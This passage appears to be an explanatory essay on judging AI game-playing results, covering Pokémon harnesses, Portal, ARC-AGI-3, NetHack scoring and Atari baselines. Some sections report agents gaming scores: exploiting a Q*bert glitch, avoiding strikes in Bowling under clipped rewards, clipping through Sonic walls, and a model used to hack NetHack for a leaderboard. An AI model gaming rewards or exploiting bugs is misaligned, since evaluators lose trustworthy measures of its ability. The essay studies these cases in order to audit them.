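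Bradshaw thought Claude arguably had the better navigation tool. A reader disagreed, because Claude's tool could only reach tiles on screen, while Gemini's could plan a route halfway across a map. Zhang had added Gemini's tool mid-run, on 14 April, and it solved a maze that had held the model up. He had also told Gemini to speak to a certain character twice, to get around what he described as a bug in the game.

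Zhang was open about all this. He asked viewers not to treat his stream as a benchmark, and when one asked why Gemini was doing better, he credited his framework. Bradshaw agreed that nobody could tell which model was better. Another reader complained that Bradshaw was refuting a claim nobody had made, since the streams were obviously for fun. That is fair to Zhang, but a chart showing both models still encourages people to compare them. Bradshaw estimated that a rigorous test would take at least ten full playthroughs and perhaps a year, by which time there would be new models.

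Gemini finished the game on 2 May, after 813 hours. Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), presents the run as an example of the model's abilities and states that Zhang changed the harness along the way. On LessWrong, a reader of Bradshaw's thread *Gemini 2.5 Pro just beat Pokémon Blue* (2025) asked whether the final harness could get through the whole game, because a late change might have broken something that worked earlier. Zhang's second run, which began on 22 May, showed that it could. He kept the harness unchanged and let the agent play by itself, and it finished in 406.5 hours with 36,801 actions, down from about 106,500. The improvement can't be attributed to the harness alone, because Zhang had also switched to a newer version of Gemini.

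*A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) reprints Google's description of the harness. Every 25 turns, another copy of Gemini looked at the same information and criticised the play. Two more copies had special prompts, one for finding paths and one for the boulder puzzles near the end of the game. The Gemini report presents the results as evidence of the model's reasoning, and Gemini did work out paths of 50 actions or more. But Zhang had noticed that the model needed a pathfinder, and he had told it which search algorithm to follow.

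Zhang also tested the agent without screenshots for one part of the game, and it played about as well using only text. The run is therefore poor evidence that Gemini could understand what was on the screen.

OpenAI's o3 became the second model to finish, in about 388 hours and 18,000 actions, also with an elaborate harness. Claude Opus 4, using Hershey's simpler harness, had not earned its fourth badge after about 380 hours. Anthropic's launch announcement had praised Opus 4's memory and mentioned a "Navigation Guide" it wrote while playing Pokémon, but gave no figure for its progress. When a Wired reporter asked, Hershey said Opus 4 had got no further than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Bradshaw found the omission suspicious and thought Opus 4 could very likely finish with a harness like those the other models used.

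### Three models on nearly the same harness

An anonymous friend of Bradshaw's did what the streams couldn't and ran Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 on one harness, which he based on code that Hershey had released. In *Research Notes* (2025), the friend describes adding one aid at a time:

- Claude hardly used the navigation tool at first. Part of the trouble was that it couldn't tell which tile was which, so the friend printed coordinates on the screenshot.
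- Labels that the model could attach to places stopped it from forgetting where it had seen a building. A wrong label could mislead it for hundreds of actions.
- Coloured marks on tiles it had already visited did little, until the prompt told Claude to use them for a depth-first search (following one path to its end before trying the next).
- Red marks on impassable tiles reduced the attempts to walk through furniture but didn't stop them.
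- A line of text giving the current location, read from the game's memory, kept the models from inventing one. The prompt had to insist that the line was correct.
- The critic often broke a loop, but sometimes it repeated the first model's mistake.
- Maps that the models drew for themselves probably did more harm than good.

No model clearly won. Gemini's vision was slightly better, and Claude abandoned false assumptions sooner. o3 played the best opening but then spent 800 actions treating the wrong building as a Pokémon Center. The friend suspected that Gemini had got further on the streams partly because it could recognise a tree the player has to cut down, though he hadn't tested this.

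These were informal trials of the early game and cost about $30 per 2,000 steps, so they can't rank the models. But they undermine the idea that Gemini's lead on the streams showed a large difference in ability. They also show that "the same harness" is hard to define. o3 often missed information returned as the result of a tool call, a format that worked for Claude, so the friend had to send it in a separate message.

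Agents using the same software can still face unequal conditions. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports an experiment on how agents treat each other, in which nine agents played Pokémon Red through the same open-source harness. The three Anthropic models shared an account key, and its usage limits slowed two of them. A ranking by progress per hour would have penalised those two for the account's limits.

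### What viewers noticed

People who watch a stream for weeks see patterns that a short test would miss. The *Gemini 2.5* report describes one called "panic." When Gemini's Pokémon were low on health or running out of uses for their moves, it repeatedly wrote that it needed to heal them or leave the dungeon at once. Its play got visibly worse at the same time, and for whole stretches it forgot to use the pathfinder. This happened often enough that people in the Twitch chat learned to recognize it.

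The report concludes that this state seems to go together with poorer reasoning. It treats the panic as simulated and does not claim that Gemini feels fear. The evidence is an observed pattern, without a count or a control. Health tends to be low in difficult dungeons, where an agent might play badly anyway. An auditor with the logs could compare how often the agent used the pathfinder at high and low health in the same dungeon.

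Viewers were worse at predicting how a run would end. According to *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up* (2026), they regularly declared Claude Opus 4.5's run doomed and asked Hershey to step in, and then Claude stumbled on the solution. Claude spent more than 50,000 steps in one office building because it kept ignoring a key card on the floor. If Hershey had stepped in, nobody would have known that Claude could get out unaided.

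### The runs of 2026

Claude finally finished Pokémon Red in May 2026, with Opus 4.7. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* (2026), which a friend of Bradshaw's wrote and Bradshaw edited, attributes this mainly to better vision. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had both got stuck in Victory Road, the last cave, where the player has to push boulders onto switches. According to the article, they got stuck because they didn't see the switches. A viewer replied that Opus 4.6 could see them but dismissed them as decoration, so the problem was mostly reasoning.

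Hershey had changed the harness again before this run, adding tools for zooming in on the screen and saving screenshots. Opus 4.7 could see the switches without the zoom, though the tool looks like a fix for the problem with them. One viewer thought a smaller change had mattered more. The model could now press a button several times in one step during menus and dialogue, so escaping from random battles took fewer steps. Another viewer pointed out that longer sequences of presses make step counts hard to compare with those of earlier runs. Viewers also thought Claude had been lucky to throw away the item that teaches Dig, because earlier versions had used that move to leave caves and lost their progress on the puzzles inside.

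Hershey had also reduced the help in some ways over time, removing the critic and some of the hints. Several readers asked how the older models would do on the new harness, but nobody had run them on it, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from Opus 4.7. Gemini had also finished with a comparably light harness about two months earlier, though it could write its own pathfinding programs.

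The fastest Claude run came later, when a model called Fable finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, using only screen images. The hours in the table come from Bradshaw's thread and the Gemini report. The last column divides them by Bradshaw's estimates of how long an average person takes, which are 26 hours for Red (used here for Blue too) and 30 for FireRed.

| Model | Game | Harness | Hours | Multiple of human time |
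|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, first run | Blue | elaborate, changed during the run | 813 | 31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, second run | Blue | elaborate, fixed | 406.5 | 16 |
| o3 | Red | elaborate | about 388 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Red | light | 325 | 12.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | FireRed | elaborate | about 51 | 1.7 |
| Claude Fable | FireRed | screen images only | just over 50 | 1.7 |

The improvement is too large for harnesses to explain, since the fastest run had the least help. But that run is also the hardest to audit. The public got two short, edited videos instead of a full stream, and one of the videos soon disappeared. Bradshaw also reports that, for the first time, there is some reason to suspect that the training data included recordings of earlier runs. Fable may well be as good as the figure suggests, but viewers can't check it the way they checked Opus 4.7.

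Help can also come from another model. In September 2026 a developer announced that Jev, a decision program that isn't a language model, had finished Pokémon Red in under a week. Downing (2026) reports in *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* that Claude Opus 5 had helped Jev when it got stuck.

### GPT-6 Astra in Portal

In the same month an enthusiast called CozyBlaze had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra play Portal, a 3D puzzle game in which the player moves between rooms by shooting linked holes into the walls. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that the model finished after 3,336 tool calls, which would have cost $571.18 at OpenAI's usual prices. CozyBlaze released a video of about two hours with the pauses removed, as well as the full streams, which last about 24 hours. An auditor can go through the same list of possible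 help:

| Kind of help | In the Portal run |
|---|---|
| Data from the game | the character's coordinates and the camera angle, with each screenshot |
| Map, navigation tool or critic | none reported |
| Written hints | none, according to CozyBlaze, who only told the model to complete the game |
| Pauses | the game froze before every sequence of inputs |
| Resets | viewers can look for reloaded saves in the full streams |
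| Human intervention | one instruction after the ending, to let the credits play |
| Walkthroughs | web search was off, but the training data probably included some |

The details about hints, web search and the camera come from the Taiwanese site KOCPC.

The pauses helped the model most. The 3,336 calls were spread over 24 hours, an average of one every 26 seconds, but the game was in active play for only two hours, or about two seconds per call. A human player has to aim, jump and dodge while the game keeps running. Someone who sees only the short video could easily believe that the model did too.

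The run supports the claim that GPT-6 Astra can get through a long 3D game without a person at the controls when it is given its exact position and as much time as it needs between moves. That is still impressive, because the model had to turn pictures and numbers into a working plan in every room. The run doesn't show that the model can play in real time or from the picture alone, and one success isn't enough to estimate how often it would succeed.

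Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra AI model beats Valve's Portal game solo in 24 hours* called Portal an unfamiliar environment and said the model was far ahead of others in spatial reasoning. tbreak's *GPT-6 Astra completes Portal* rightly objected to the first claim, since players have documented the game's rooms and solutions in detail. Supporting the second claim would require having other models play Portal through the same harness. CozyBlaze made neither claim and said that nobody should treat the run as a benchmark.

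### One model, two scores

Pokémon runs differ in so many ways that nobody can measure the effect of the harness. ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, comes much closer to measuring it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which made the test, ran GPT-6 Astra on it with two harnesses. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model's best score was 62.7 per cent with one and 99.9 per cent with the other.

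Neither harness gave the model maps or hints. With the standard harness, the model carried forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness kept the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations, using features OpenAI had designed for this. It was also cheaper, at about $19,000 to $26,000.

The two best scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons before it answers. When the settings are equal, the gap between the harnesses ranges from 36 points at the highest setting to 80 at "low", where the model scored 17.5 per cent with the standard harness and 98.0 with the Provider Adapter. The amount of reasoning hardly mattered with the Provider Adapter, and every score was above 96 per cent. Someone who had tested only the standard harness would have concluded that the amount of reasoning was decisive.

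ARC Prize now publishes both figures because the standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with its maker's own tools. There is a good case for using the Provider Adapter to compare models with people, who don't forget their reasoning after every move, but a chart has to use one setup throughout.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported the score as 99.9 per cent. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out on his blog that Astra had scored 62.7 with the default harness. A user called intenex found a worse problem in kibae's Hacker News thread *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI's chart gave the older GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8 per cent, although the company itself estimated that Sol would score about 30 with the harness used for Astra. Astra would still have been far ahead, but more than a fifth of its apparent lead came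 from the difference in harnesses.

OpenAI told Fortune that the harness and the reasoning level both affect such scores (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*). An earlier draft of the announcement gave 98.6 per cent, which matches ARC Prize's result for the Provider Adapter at the highest reasoning setting. The 99.9 per cent figure came from a lower reasoning setting that happened to score better.

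## Does the score measure the skill? NetHack and Atari

The makers of ARC-AGI-3 could decide what a point on their test should measure. For NetHack and the Atari games, researchers measured skill using the existing points, which the games' designers had created for players. An agent can therefore earn an accurate score under fair conditions without getting much better at the game.

### How NetHack counts points

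NetHack is a roguelike, a type of game in which a player whose character dies has to start again in a new dungeon. To win, which players call ascending, the player goes down about 50 levels, takes the Amulet of Yendor from the bottom, carries it back to the top, survives five very hard final levels and offers the amulet to the character's god.

The score hardly depends on any of that. According to NetHack Wiki's *Score*, most points come from the following:

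- Killing a monster earns four times its value in experience points.
- Identifying a potion, scroll or wand by using it usually earns 10 points.
- Every piece of gold beyond the starting amount earns a point, less a tenth if the character dies.
- Every level below the first earns 50 points, and every level below the twentieth earns another 1,000, up to a limit of 10,000.
- Ascending doubles the total, unless the character has changed sides between law, neutrality and chaos.

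A player whose dungeon ends at level 45 gets 50 × 44 + 10,000 = 12,200 points for depth alone. In version 3.6 and later, that is also the lowest possible winning score. To get it, a player has to earn no other points, which means killing nothing, dropping all gold before the end and changing alignment so that the score isn't doubled. Players generally admire low-scoring wins more than high-scoring ones, and tournaments often give awards for both.

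In a 2007 tournament, the player theta won a game of NetHack with 25,360 points. HanClinto (2007), in *Theta's Devnull Low Scoring Ascension*, calculated that this was only 460 above the minimum for a win, which was about twice as high in the version of that time. Fourteen years later, the best program in a NetHack contest for AI scored more than 30,000 in one of every 20 games it played as a Valkyrie, a strong fighter. All of those games outscored theta's, though none came close to a win.

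Very high scores can also come from repetition or bugs. According to NetHack Wiki's *Bot*, a tournament player in 2003 repeatedly pasted the same list of commands into the game until the score overflowed its 32-bit counter. Another player, Berry, used a bug that duplicates gold and ascended with 9,223,372,036,854,775,807 points, the most that a 64-bit counter can hold. *Using Genius AI Models for Important Things* (2026) describes a hobbyist who had GPT-5.6 Daybreak Blue look for security holes in NetHack, used one to crash the game and duplicate items, and took first place on the NetHack 5.0 leaderboard. A laboratory that reported only the score could have presented that as a superhuman result.

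### The score as a stand-in for winning

In 2020, *The NetHack Learning Environment* defined solving the game as ascending ten times in a row, with random characters and in dungeons the agent had never seen. The longest human streak on the main public server was 61, though those players could choose their characters. The researchers thought the goal was out of reach for the foreseeable future, so in the meantime they recommended comparing agents by their average score over 1,000 games.

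They knew this was a compromise. They cited the players' wiki to warn that experts can win while keeping their score low, and doubted that training an agent to maximise its score would be enough for it to win. They still thought the score was a sensible guide to early progress, because it rises with depth, kills, gold and knowledge of items.

Their own results already showed that a higher score did not always go with greater depth. Monk agents trained on the score averaged 748 points and reached dungeon level 5.4 on average. Monks trained to uncover new parts of the map scored less but reached level 5.5. The researchers thought this made sense for agents that avoid fights, and noted that human players use the same tactic. Monsters become more dangerous as the character gains experience, so staying weak early on can help.

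The NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge ranked entries by number of ascensions, then by median score, then by mean score. No entry ascended, so the median decided the contest. AutoAscend, the hand-written program, won with a median of 5,300. Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022), in *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge*, called this only just above a beginner's score. The wiki puts a beginner's score at under 2,000 for most characters.

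Hand-written programs took the top three places. The best of them had a median score nearly three times that of the best neural entry, which itself used a neural network only for fighting and hand-written rules for everything else. The organisers thought programmers had an advantage because they could write down what they knew about the game, such as when to pray for food or look for a town. A neural network had to learn such plans from rewards that might come thousands of moves later.

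The organisers conceded that the score doesn't directly correspond to progress towards ascension, but argued that it generally correlates with good play. They pointed out that the minimum winning score is 12,200, while the average in a sample of 20,000 human wins was 6.98 million. Those figures show that people who win usually score highly, but not that an agent gets closer to winning by raising its score from 2,000 to 5,000.

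The recordings from the contest are a reason to doubt that the score measures skill. The median depends only on the game in the middle of the ranking, so entrants gained nothing by improving a game that was already well above it. Some programs stopped playing once they reached a certain score, to save time. Others stayed on the top levels to protect weak characters from dangerous monsters. Food runs out there, which the organisers thought helped explain why so many characters starved.

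Researchers kept using the score anyway. *diff History for Neural Language Agents* (2023) calls it a measure of "meaningful progress" and uses it to evaluate its agents.

### BALROG's progression measure

*BALROG* (2024), a collection of games for testing language models, replaced NetHack's score with a measure built from recorded human games, because winning scores range from a few hundred thousand points to several million. For each human game, its developers noted the deepest dungeon level, the highest experience level and whether the player ascended (won the game). They could then estimate how often people who had reached a given dungeon or experience level went on to win.

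If an agent reaches dungeon level d and experience level x, its progression is

P = max{Pr(win | reached d), Pr(win | reached x)}.

Suppose 1,000 people reached dungeon level 12 and 80 of them won, while 1,000 reached experience level 8 and 50 of them won. An agent that reached both levels would have a progression of 8 per cent. The starting levels count as 0 and winning as 100.

This measure is much closer than the score to what players care about, and an agent can't raise it indefinitely by killing weak monsters, because each new experience level takes more of them. But a progression of 8 per cent doesn't mean that the agent has an 8 per cent chance of winning or has finished 8 per cent of the game. People who reach dungeon level 12 usually have good equipment and some idea of what comes next. An agent may just have run down the stairs, and it still gets full credit for its depth because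 the formula takes the higher of the two figures. An auditor could check for this by comparing how long agents and people survive after first reaching the same dungeon level.

In BALROG's first results, OpenAI's o1-preview scored highest, at 1.57 per cent, followed by GPT-4o at 0.37 per cent. Four of the nine models tested on text alone scored zero. The best single game, by Gemini 1.5 Pro, ended at dungeon level 3 and experience level 4.

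The choice of commands can change the score as much as the choice of model. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) tested GPT-5 in 32 games with single actions and 32 with coded skills, which combine many actions into one command. GPT-5's progression was 1.78 per cent with single actions and 4.64 per cent with skills. It got past the first level in only a third of the single-action games, which cost about $50 each, but reached level 5.7 on average with skills, for about $6 a game.

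### What the interface left out

*Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment*, a 2026 analysis, traces some of the poor results to the software between the agent and the game. NetHack often opens a menu, such as when a player picks up an item from a pile or puts one in a bag. Many agents that don't use language models see only part of the menu or none of it, so they may not detect that it is open and may select items from it while trying to walk.

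Using an item is also difficult. When a player presses t to throw something, the game lists the letters of suitable items, such as "abh". The agent has to match each letter with an entry in its inventory, which it may not be able to see either. Many agents aren't told which role they are playing, although a wizard and a Valkyrie need quite different strategies.

The researchers changed the interface so that an agent could read menus and choose an option directly, see its inventory at all times and know its role. They tried each change in a small test room. In one, the agent had to read a menu to pick up the right gem from a pile of two. The changes worked in those rooms, but together they produced only a modest improvement in the full game. So the interface had prevented agents from using parts of NetHack, but it wasn't the main reason they played badly. The complaint about menus also matters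 less for language models, which usually receive the screen as text.

The same work criticises the score more directly than the contest organisers had. Monsters keep appearing on every level, so an agent can stay near the top of the dungeon and collect points for as long as it survives. Killing a monster worth 20 experience points adds 80 points to the score, and 153 such kills are enough to pass the minimum winning score. The score has no upper limit, so an agent that maximised it perfectly would never finish the game.

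As an alternative to the score, the researchers propose counting the distinct map squares an agent has seen. The number of squares is finite, so an agent that kept seeing new ones would eventually have to visit the last level. They observed that agents trained on this count went deeper than those trained on the score. In 2020 the difference in depth had been negligible, so the benefit may depend on the training method or the new interface. The count is also more useful for training than for judging a finished agent, because a skilled player who takes a short route to victory sees fewer squares than a cautious one who explores everything and then dies. An agent can also satisfy a narrow test without doing the task, as when one hallucinated its way to a goal in *AI Finds A Way* (2026).

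*Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* also mistakenly puts the number of ascensions by non-human agents at zero, an error that NetHack players could have corrected. The players' wiki records one on 25 January 2015, by a program based on BotHack, a hand-written bot. A second bot, SWAGGINZZZ, won in 2019 by predicting the game's random numbers, which the rules of the 2020 environment forbid. Hambro and colleagues had been more careful and wrote only that they knew of no bot that had won in version 3.6.6.

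The published objections to using the score as a test for AI came from researchers and contest organisers. The researchers drew on documentation that players had written for their own purposes, which explained how the score works and how to win with a very low one.

### The first win by a language model

On 21 September 2026, GPT-6 Astra ascended as a dwarvish Valkyrie called CodexDelver after 37,140 turns. Kenny (2026) reports in *An LLM Beat NetHack* that this was the model's third attempt and that it had nearly won the first. He believes this is the first recorded ascension by a language model. The run counts as 100 per cent by BALROG's definition.

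Kenny is a hobbyist who has never won NetHack himself. In January he thought a model would need a carefully hand-built harness to win. Astra wrote its own harness, and Kenny didn't read the code. The harness gave the model the game's text screen with some added structure, let it send several commands at once, used helper programs for tedious jobs and kept notes in files. The model could also look things up while it played, including in NetHack's source code.

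The win is easy to verify because Astra played on Hardfought, a public server that keeps its own record of each game. Kenny linked to that record and published all three runs, including the two that failed. Astra could consult reference material while playing, as many people do. But one win in three attempts with one of the easiest characters falls far short of the 2020 standard, which requires ten wins in a row with random characters.

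Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026) make a similar criticism in *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, attributing earlier wins by bots and by Astra to lucky dungeons and "beginner-friendly" roles. They work for Antithesis, a software-testing company, and were announcing their own system, which finds a way to win in nearly 80 per cent of dungeons within five minutes. They have an obvious interest in playing down the earlier wins, but their point about roles is correct, and Hambro and colleagues had found the same large differences between roles in 2021.

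Antithesis's figure comes from searching for a winning sequence of moves in a given dungeon, whereas Astra played on a public server and couldn't take back a move. The rules of the 2020 environment forbid reloading an earlier position during a test, so a search that goes back and tries again wouldn't qualify. An auditor who sees "beats NetHack" in an announcement should ask whether the agent could return to earlier positions.

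### The Atari tester

In Atari games the score is usually the whole aim, so few people would object to it as a measure. The problem is the human score researchers compare it with. When DeepMind announced "human-level control" of Atari games in 2015, the human scores came from a games tester who had limited practice at each game. Later papers reused the tester's scores as their baseline.

They normally report a human-normalised score,

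H = (a − r)/(h − r),

where a is the agent's score, h is the tester's and r is what a program gets by pressing buttons at random. An H of 0 per cent is as good as random play, and 100 per cent is as good as the tester. Many papers called anything higher superhuman.

In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) called the tester a beginner and replaced h with w, the human world record. They found records for 58 of the 61 games in the test on Twin Galaxies, a site where players register high scores. They then evaluated Rainbow, one of the best agents of the time, and Rainbow-IQN, their improved version of it.

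In Space Invaders, random play scores 136.15, the tester scored 1,668.7 and the record was 621,535. Rainbow-IQN scored 7,385.4. Compared with the tester, that is

(7,385.4 − 136.15)/(1,668.7 − 136.15) = 7,249.25/1,532.55 = 4.73,

or 473 per cent. Compared with the record, it is

7,249.25/(621,535 − 136.15) = 0.0117,

or 1.2 per cent. The same games look superhuman on one scale and hopeless on the other. Two more games give a similar picture, although in Ms. Pac-Man the agent didn't even match the tester:

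| Game | Random | Tester | Record | Rainbow-IQN | Compared with tester | Compared with record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 136 | 1,669 | 621,535 | 7,385 | 473% | 1.2% |
| Asterix | 269 | 8,503 | 1,000,000 | 28,015 | 337% | 2.8% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 243 | 6,952 | 290,090 | 6,091 | 87% | 2.0% |

Across all the games with a record, Rainbow-IQN's median was 3.1 per cent. It beat the record in four.

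The researchers also put the records on the old scale, where the median record was about 4,400 per cent of the tester's result and the mean was 99,300 per cent. Rainbow's published median was about 200 per cent and its mean about 800 per cent. The mean of the records is not much use, because Video Pinball alone accounts for about 85 per cent of it. The tester scored 17,668 in that game and random play scored 15,721, so every 1,947 points added 100 per cent.

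### Longer games, and what the agents learned

Time limits had made the comparison with people even harder. Some researchers stopped each game after 5 minutes and others after 30, while record holders had played for hours. Toromanoff and colleagues let a game go on for up to 100 hours, unless the agent went 5 minutes without scoring. Rainbow-IQN beat no records with the 5-minute limit, one with the 30-minute limit and four with the 100-hour limit.

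In three of those four games, Atlantis, Defender and Asteroids, the agent was still alive and scoring after 100 hours. It had learned to play well enough not to lose, and from then on its score depended only on how long the researchers let it continue. Human players have to stop to sleep, so any claim that the agent is superhuman at these three games rests partly on its stamina.

Sometimes the training method gave the agent a different goal from the one the score measures. To make games with large and small scores easier to learn together, researchers had limited every reward to between −1 and 1. In Bowling, ten strikes in a row earn a single reward of 300, which the agent received as 1. It learned to avoid strikes and knock the pins down a few at a time, because that gave it more rewards.

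### How far to trust the records

World records are a harsh standard because a record is the best game anyone has registered over many years, whereas the agent's score is its average over 100 consecutive games. Even a record holder's average would fall well below the record. A tester with limited practice is also a poor comparison, because Rainbow-IQN had trained on 200 million frames of each game, about 926 hours at normal speed. The average scores of experienced players would be a better baseline than either, if somebody collected them under the same conditions.

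The records also have faults. Three in the list are exactly 999,999 and four are exactly 1,000,000, which suggests that the players could have scored more if the counter had gone higher or they had had the patience to continue. Toromanoff and colleagues had to estimate four other records from information such as the distance driven in the racing game Enduro.

Some Atari records were not genuine. In January 2018 Twin Galaxies removed every score by Todd Rogers, a famous record holder, after a dispute over his time of 5.51 seconds in the racing game Dragster. The speedrunner Eric Koziel had found from the game's code that no time under 5.57 seconds was possible. Dragster isn't one of the 61 games, and Toromanoff and colleagues copied their list 18 months after the removal. Anyone who uses such a list still needs to give its date, as they did, because moderators may later remove a record that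 an agent had failed to beat.

In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human tester in all 57 games of the usual set. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) disputed the claim that this was superhuman and compiled human records for all 57. *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022) counted the games in which an agent at least equals the record, which its own agent did in 22. That count is easier to understand than a mean of several thousand per cent, and Video Pinball can't distort it. But an agent gets no credit for coming close to a record, and the count depends even more than the mean on whether each record is genuine.

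## Is the behaviour a strategy, a bug or a misreading?

An agent can score a million points through skilful play or through a fault in the game, so somebody has to watch it play to find out which. A person who knows the game well can often tell from a replay whether a surprising move was good, lucky, a known glitch, a new glitch or a mistake. But first impressions can be wrong, as they were with AlphaGo's most famous move, so an auditor needs a way to test them.

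### How to read a replay

1. Identify the situation. Find the exact frame or move where the odd behaviour starts, and note the position, the score before and after, the version of the game and what the agent could see.
2. Compare it with known techniques. Search the players' wikis, bug lists, tool-assisted runs and opening databases, and ask the people who maintain them.
3. Reproduce it. In a video game, enter the same inputs on the original console and in another emulator. In a board game, have a strong engine analyse the position for a long time.
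4. Change one element. Delay an input, move an enemy, or alter the rule that decides whether the agent has succeeded.
5. Run the agent in the original and the altered situation, many times if the game has random elements, and see whether it still does the same thing.

Outsiders who can't run the agent can still do a good deal with the recording and a copy of the game.

| Reading | Evidence that supports it |
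|---|---|
| Good move | A strong engine or player still likes it after long analysis, and the agent repeats it in similar positions |
| Luck | It works once and fails in most repeats |
| Known glitch | Players' records describe the same inputs and the same effect |
| New glitch | Other people can reproduce it, and the records contain nothing like it |
| Mistake | The agent's position gets worse, and longer analysis finds a better move |

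### The blinking pyramid in Q\*bert

In Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing their colours and avoiding enemies such as a snake called Coily. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained agents on the Atari 2600 version and seven other games with an evolution strategy, a method from the 1970s. In each round, their program made 798 variants of a neural network by adding random noise, had each variant play one game, and combined the best 50 into a new network.

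One of the resulting agents finished the first level and then hopped around, apparently at random. The game didn't move on to the next level. Instead the cubes blinked and the score rose to nearly a million before time ran out. The researchers called this a bug in the game but wrote that it happened "for a reason unknown to us".

The same network played 30 games, each with a short random delay at the start, and 22 ended with low scores. The mean score was 263,242, with a standard deviation of 433,050. When the spread is so much larger than the mean, a few games are probably unlike the rest, and an auditor should watch those first. If the other eight games all triggered the bug, an auditor who ran the agent only five times would have had a 21 per cent chance of never seeing it.

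The training method explains how the network can learn to repeat an accident. Under the paper's formula, the best of the 798 variants gets about 8 per cent of the weight in the new network, however large its lead, so one lucky game has a limited effect. But if variants keep triggering the bug, they keep scoring highest and the network moves towards them.

According to the BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game*, Warren Davis, who worked on the original arcade game, said the behaviour "certainly doesn't look right". He added that he didn't know the home version's code, so his opinion couldn't establish the cause.

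Players on AtariAge, a forum for fans of old Atari games, at first suspected the emulator. In a thread started by LS650 (2018), the user Atariboy thought faulty emulation was more likely than a bug nobody had seen before. Mr SQL replied that he had seen it once on a real console but didn't know how he had triggered it. In another thread, started by mckafka99 (2018), FujiSkunk remembered seeing the bug often enough to know it was in the game. It happened when he moved the joystick during the end-of-level bonus, and he thought Coily had to be on the board. He always died before he could exploit it.

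Within a month, gsampson35 reported in the same thread that he had reproduced the bug on his own console, and he posted a video. He followed the agent's route, paused for a split second when the level ended, and then moved along the bottom two rows. If his video is genuine, the emulator can't be the only cause. But Atari Compendium, a hobbyist catalogue, reports that repeating the agent's exact moves on a real cartridge or in the Stella emulator makes a red Coily appear, and that the glitched round then ends. So it is less certain that a person can keep scoring for as long as the agent did.

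In 2020 ChildOfCv proposed a cause in LS650's thread. The game stores the countdown for the level bonus in memory right after a list of horizontal positions for falling objects. Coily sometimes moves two squares at once, and if he does this near the bottom at the end of a level, he may land in a row below the pyramid. The game would then keep writing his position over the countdown, which would never reach zero. This fits FujiSkunk's memory that Coily was always there, but ChildOfCv hadn't tested the idea. Someone could test it by watching that memory location during the glitch, then repeating the agent's moves with Coily somewhere else.

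The same training method also produced an agent that lured Coily off the pyramid by jumping when he was next to it. According to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, the agent lost a life but earned enough points from Coily's death to gain another, and it did this repeatedly. FujiSkunk said he already knew almost the same trick, but in his version the death doesn't count against the player. An auditor could check this by watching the life counter.

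Players therefore seem to have known the baiting trick and encountered the blinking pyramid without understanding it. Their accounts are memories posted after the news came out, so they are weaker evidence than a dated bug list. Kotaku's *AIs Are Getting Better At Playing Video Games...By Cheating* says that players have duplicated the glitch in tool-assisted speedruns, but doesn't identify any of those speedruns.

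An agent that trains on the score can also miss a bug that yields the maximum score. In the submarine game Seaquest, another of the eight games in *Back to Basics*, the agent dived to the bottom, shot left and right, and soon ran out of oxygen. The best network averaged about 2,850 points. A tool-assisted run on TASVideos uses the bug to reach the maximum of 999,999, by colliding with a fish in a special way for 22 minutes.

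### Sonic and the walls

On 5 April 2018 OpenAI opened a contest for programs that play the Sonic the Hedgehog games. The launch post, OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018), includes a clip of a trained agent slipping through the walls of a level to keep moving right and score more. Kotaku later described this behaviour as a result of the contest and placed it in the game's water levels. But the clip was in the announcement, so the agent can't have been a contest entry.

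Sonic players had been going through walls for years. TASVideos' *Publication History of Sonic the Hedgehog* lists a "no zips" run of the first game by a player called Aglar, dated 19 December 2011. In his notes on the site, Aglar defines a zip as a speed boost of 16 to 32 pixels per frame that Sonic gets from being inside solid ground. Players had already found zips in 13 of the game's 19 levels, and some of those zips skipped almost an entire level.

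Aglar did allow ejections, in which the game moves Sonic out of a wall without giving him any speed. He considered these normal collision detection, since the same thing happens on a tiny scale whenever Sonic lands. But one player voted against the run because he thought the distinction between ejections and zips was too narrow, and another objected to a "no zips" label next to a picture of Sonic passing through a wall. Experts can agree on how a trick works and still disagree on whether it is a glitch, so an auditor's report should describe the mechanism as well as name it.

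OpenAI's phrase "slip through the walls" could mean either a zip or an ejection. An auditor could step through the clip frame by frame and measure how far Sonic moves inside the wall. This is much easier with a modified emulator like the one Aglar used, which outlines objects and colours the solid ground. The auditor could then look for the same spot in a players' guide. For example, Speed Demos Archive's *Sonic the Hedgehog/Sonic* explains how to zip through a wall in Marble Zone and warns that each extra attempt adds six seconds.

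The general technique was old, but OpenAI's caption doesn't identify the level or the game in the series, so it isn't enough to tell whether players knew this particular shortcut.

When OpenAI announced the results in June, the best entry had scored 4,692 out of a theoretical maximum of 10,000. OpenAI noted that the winners had used general methods and concluded that "one can't cheat through this problem". The final used 11 new levels, so a shortcut memorised from an old level would have been useless. But an agent might still exploit the way the game handles walls on any level, and a low score doesn't rule that out. To check, somebody who knew the tricks would have to watch the runs.

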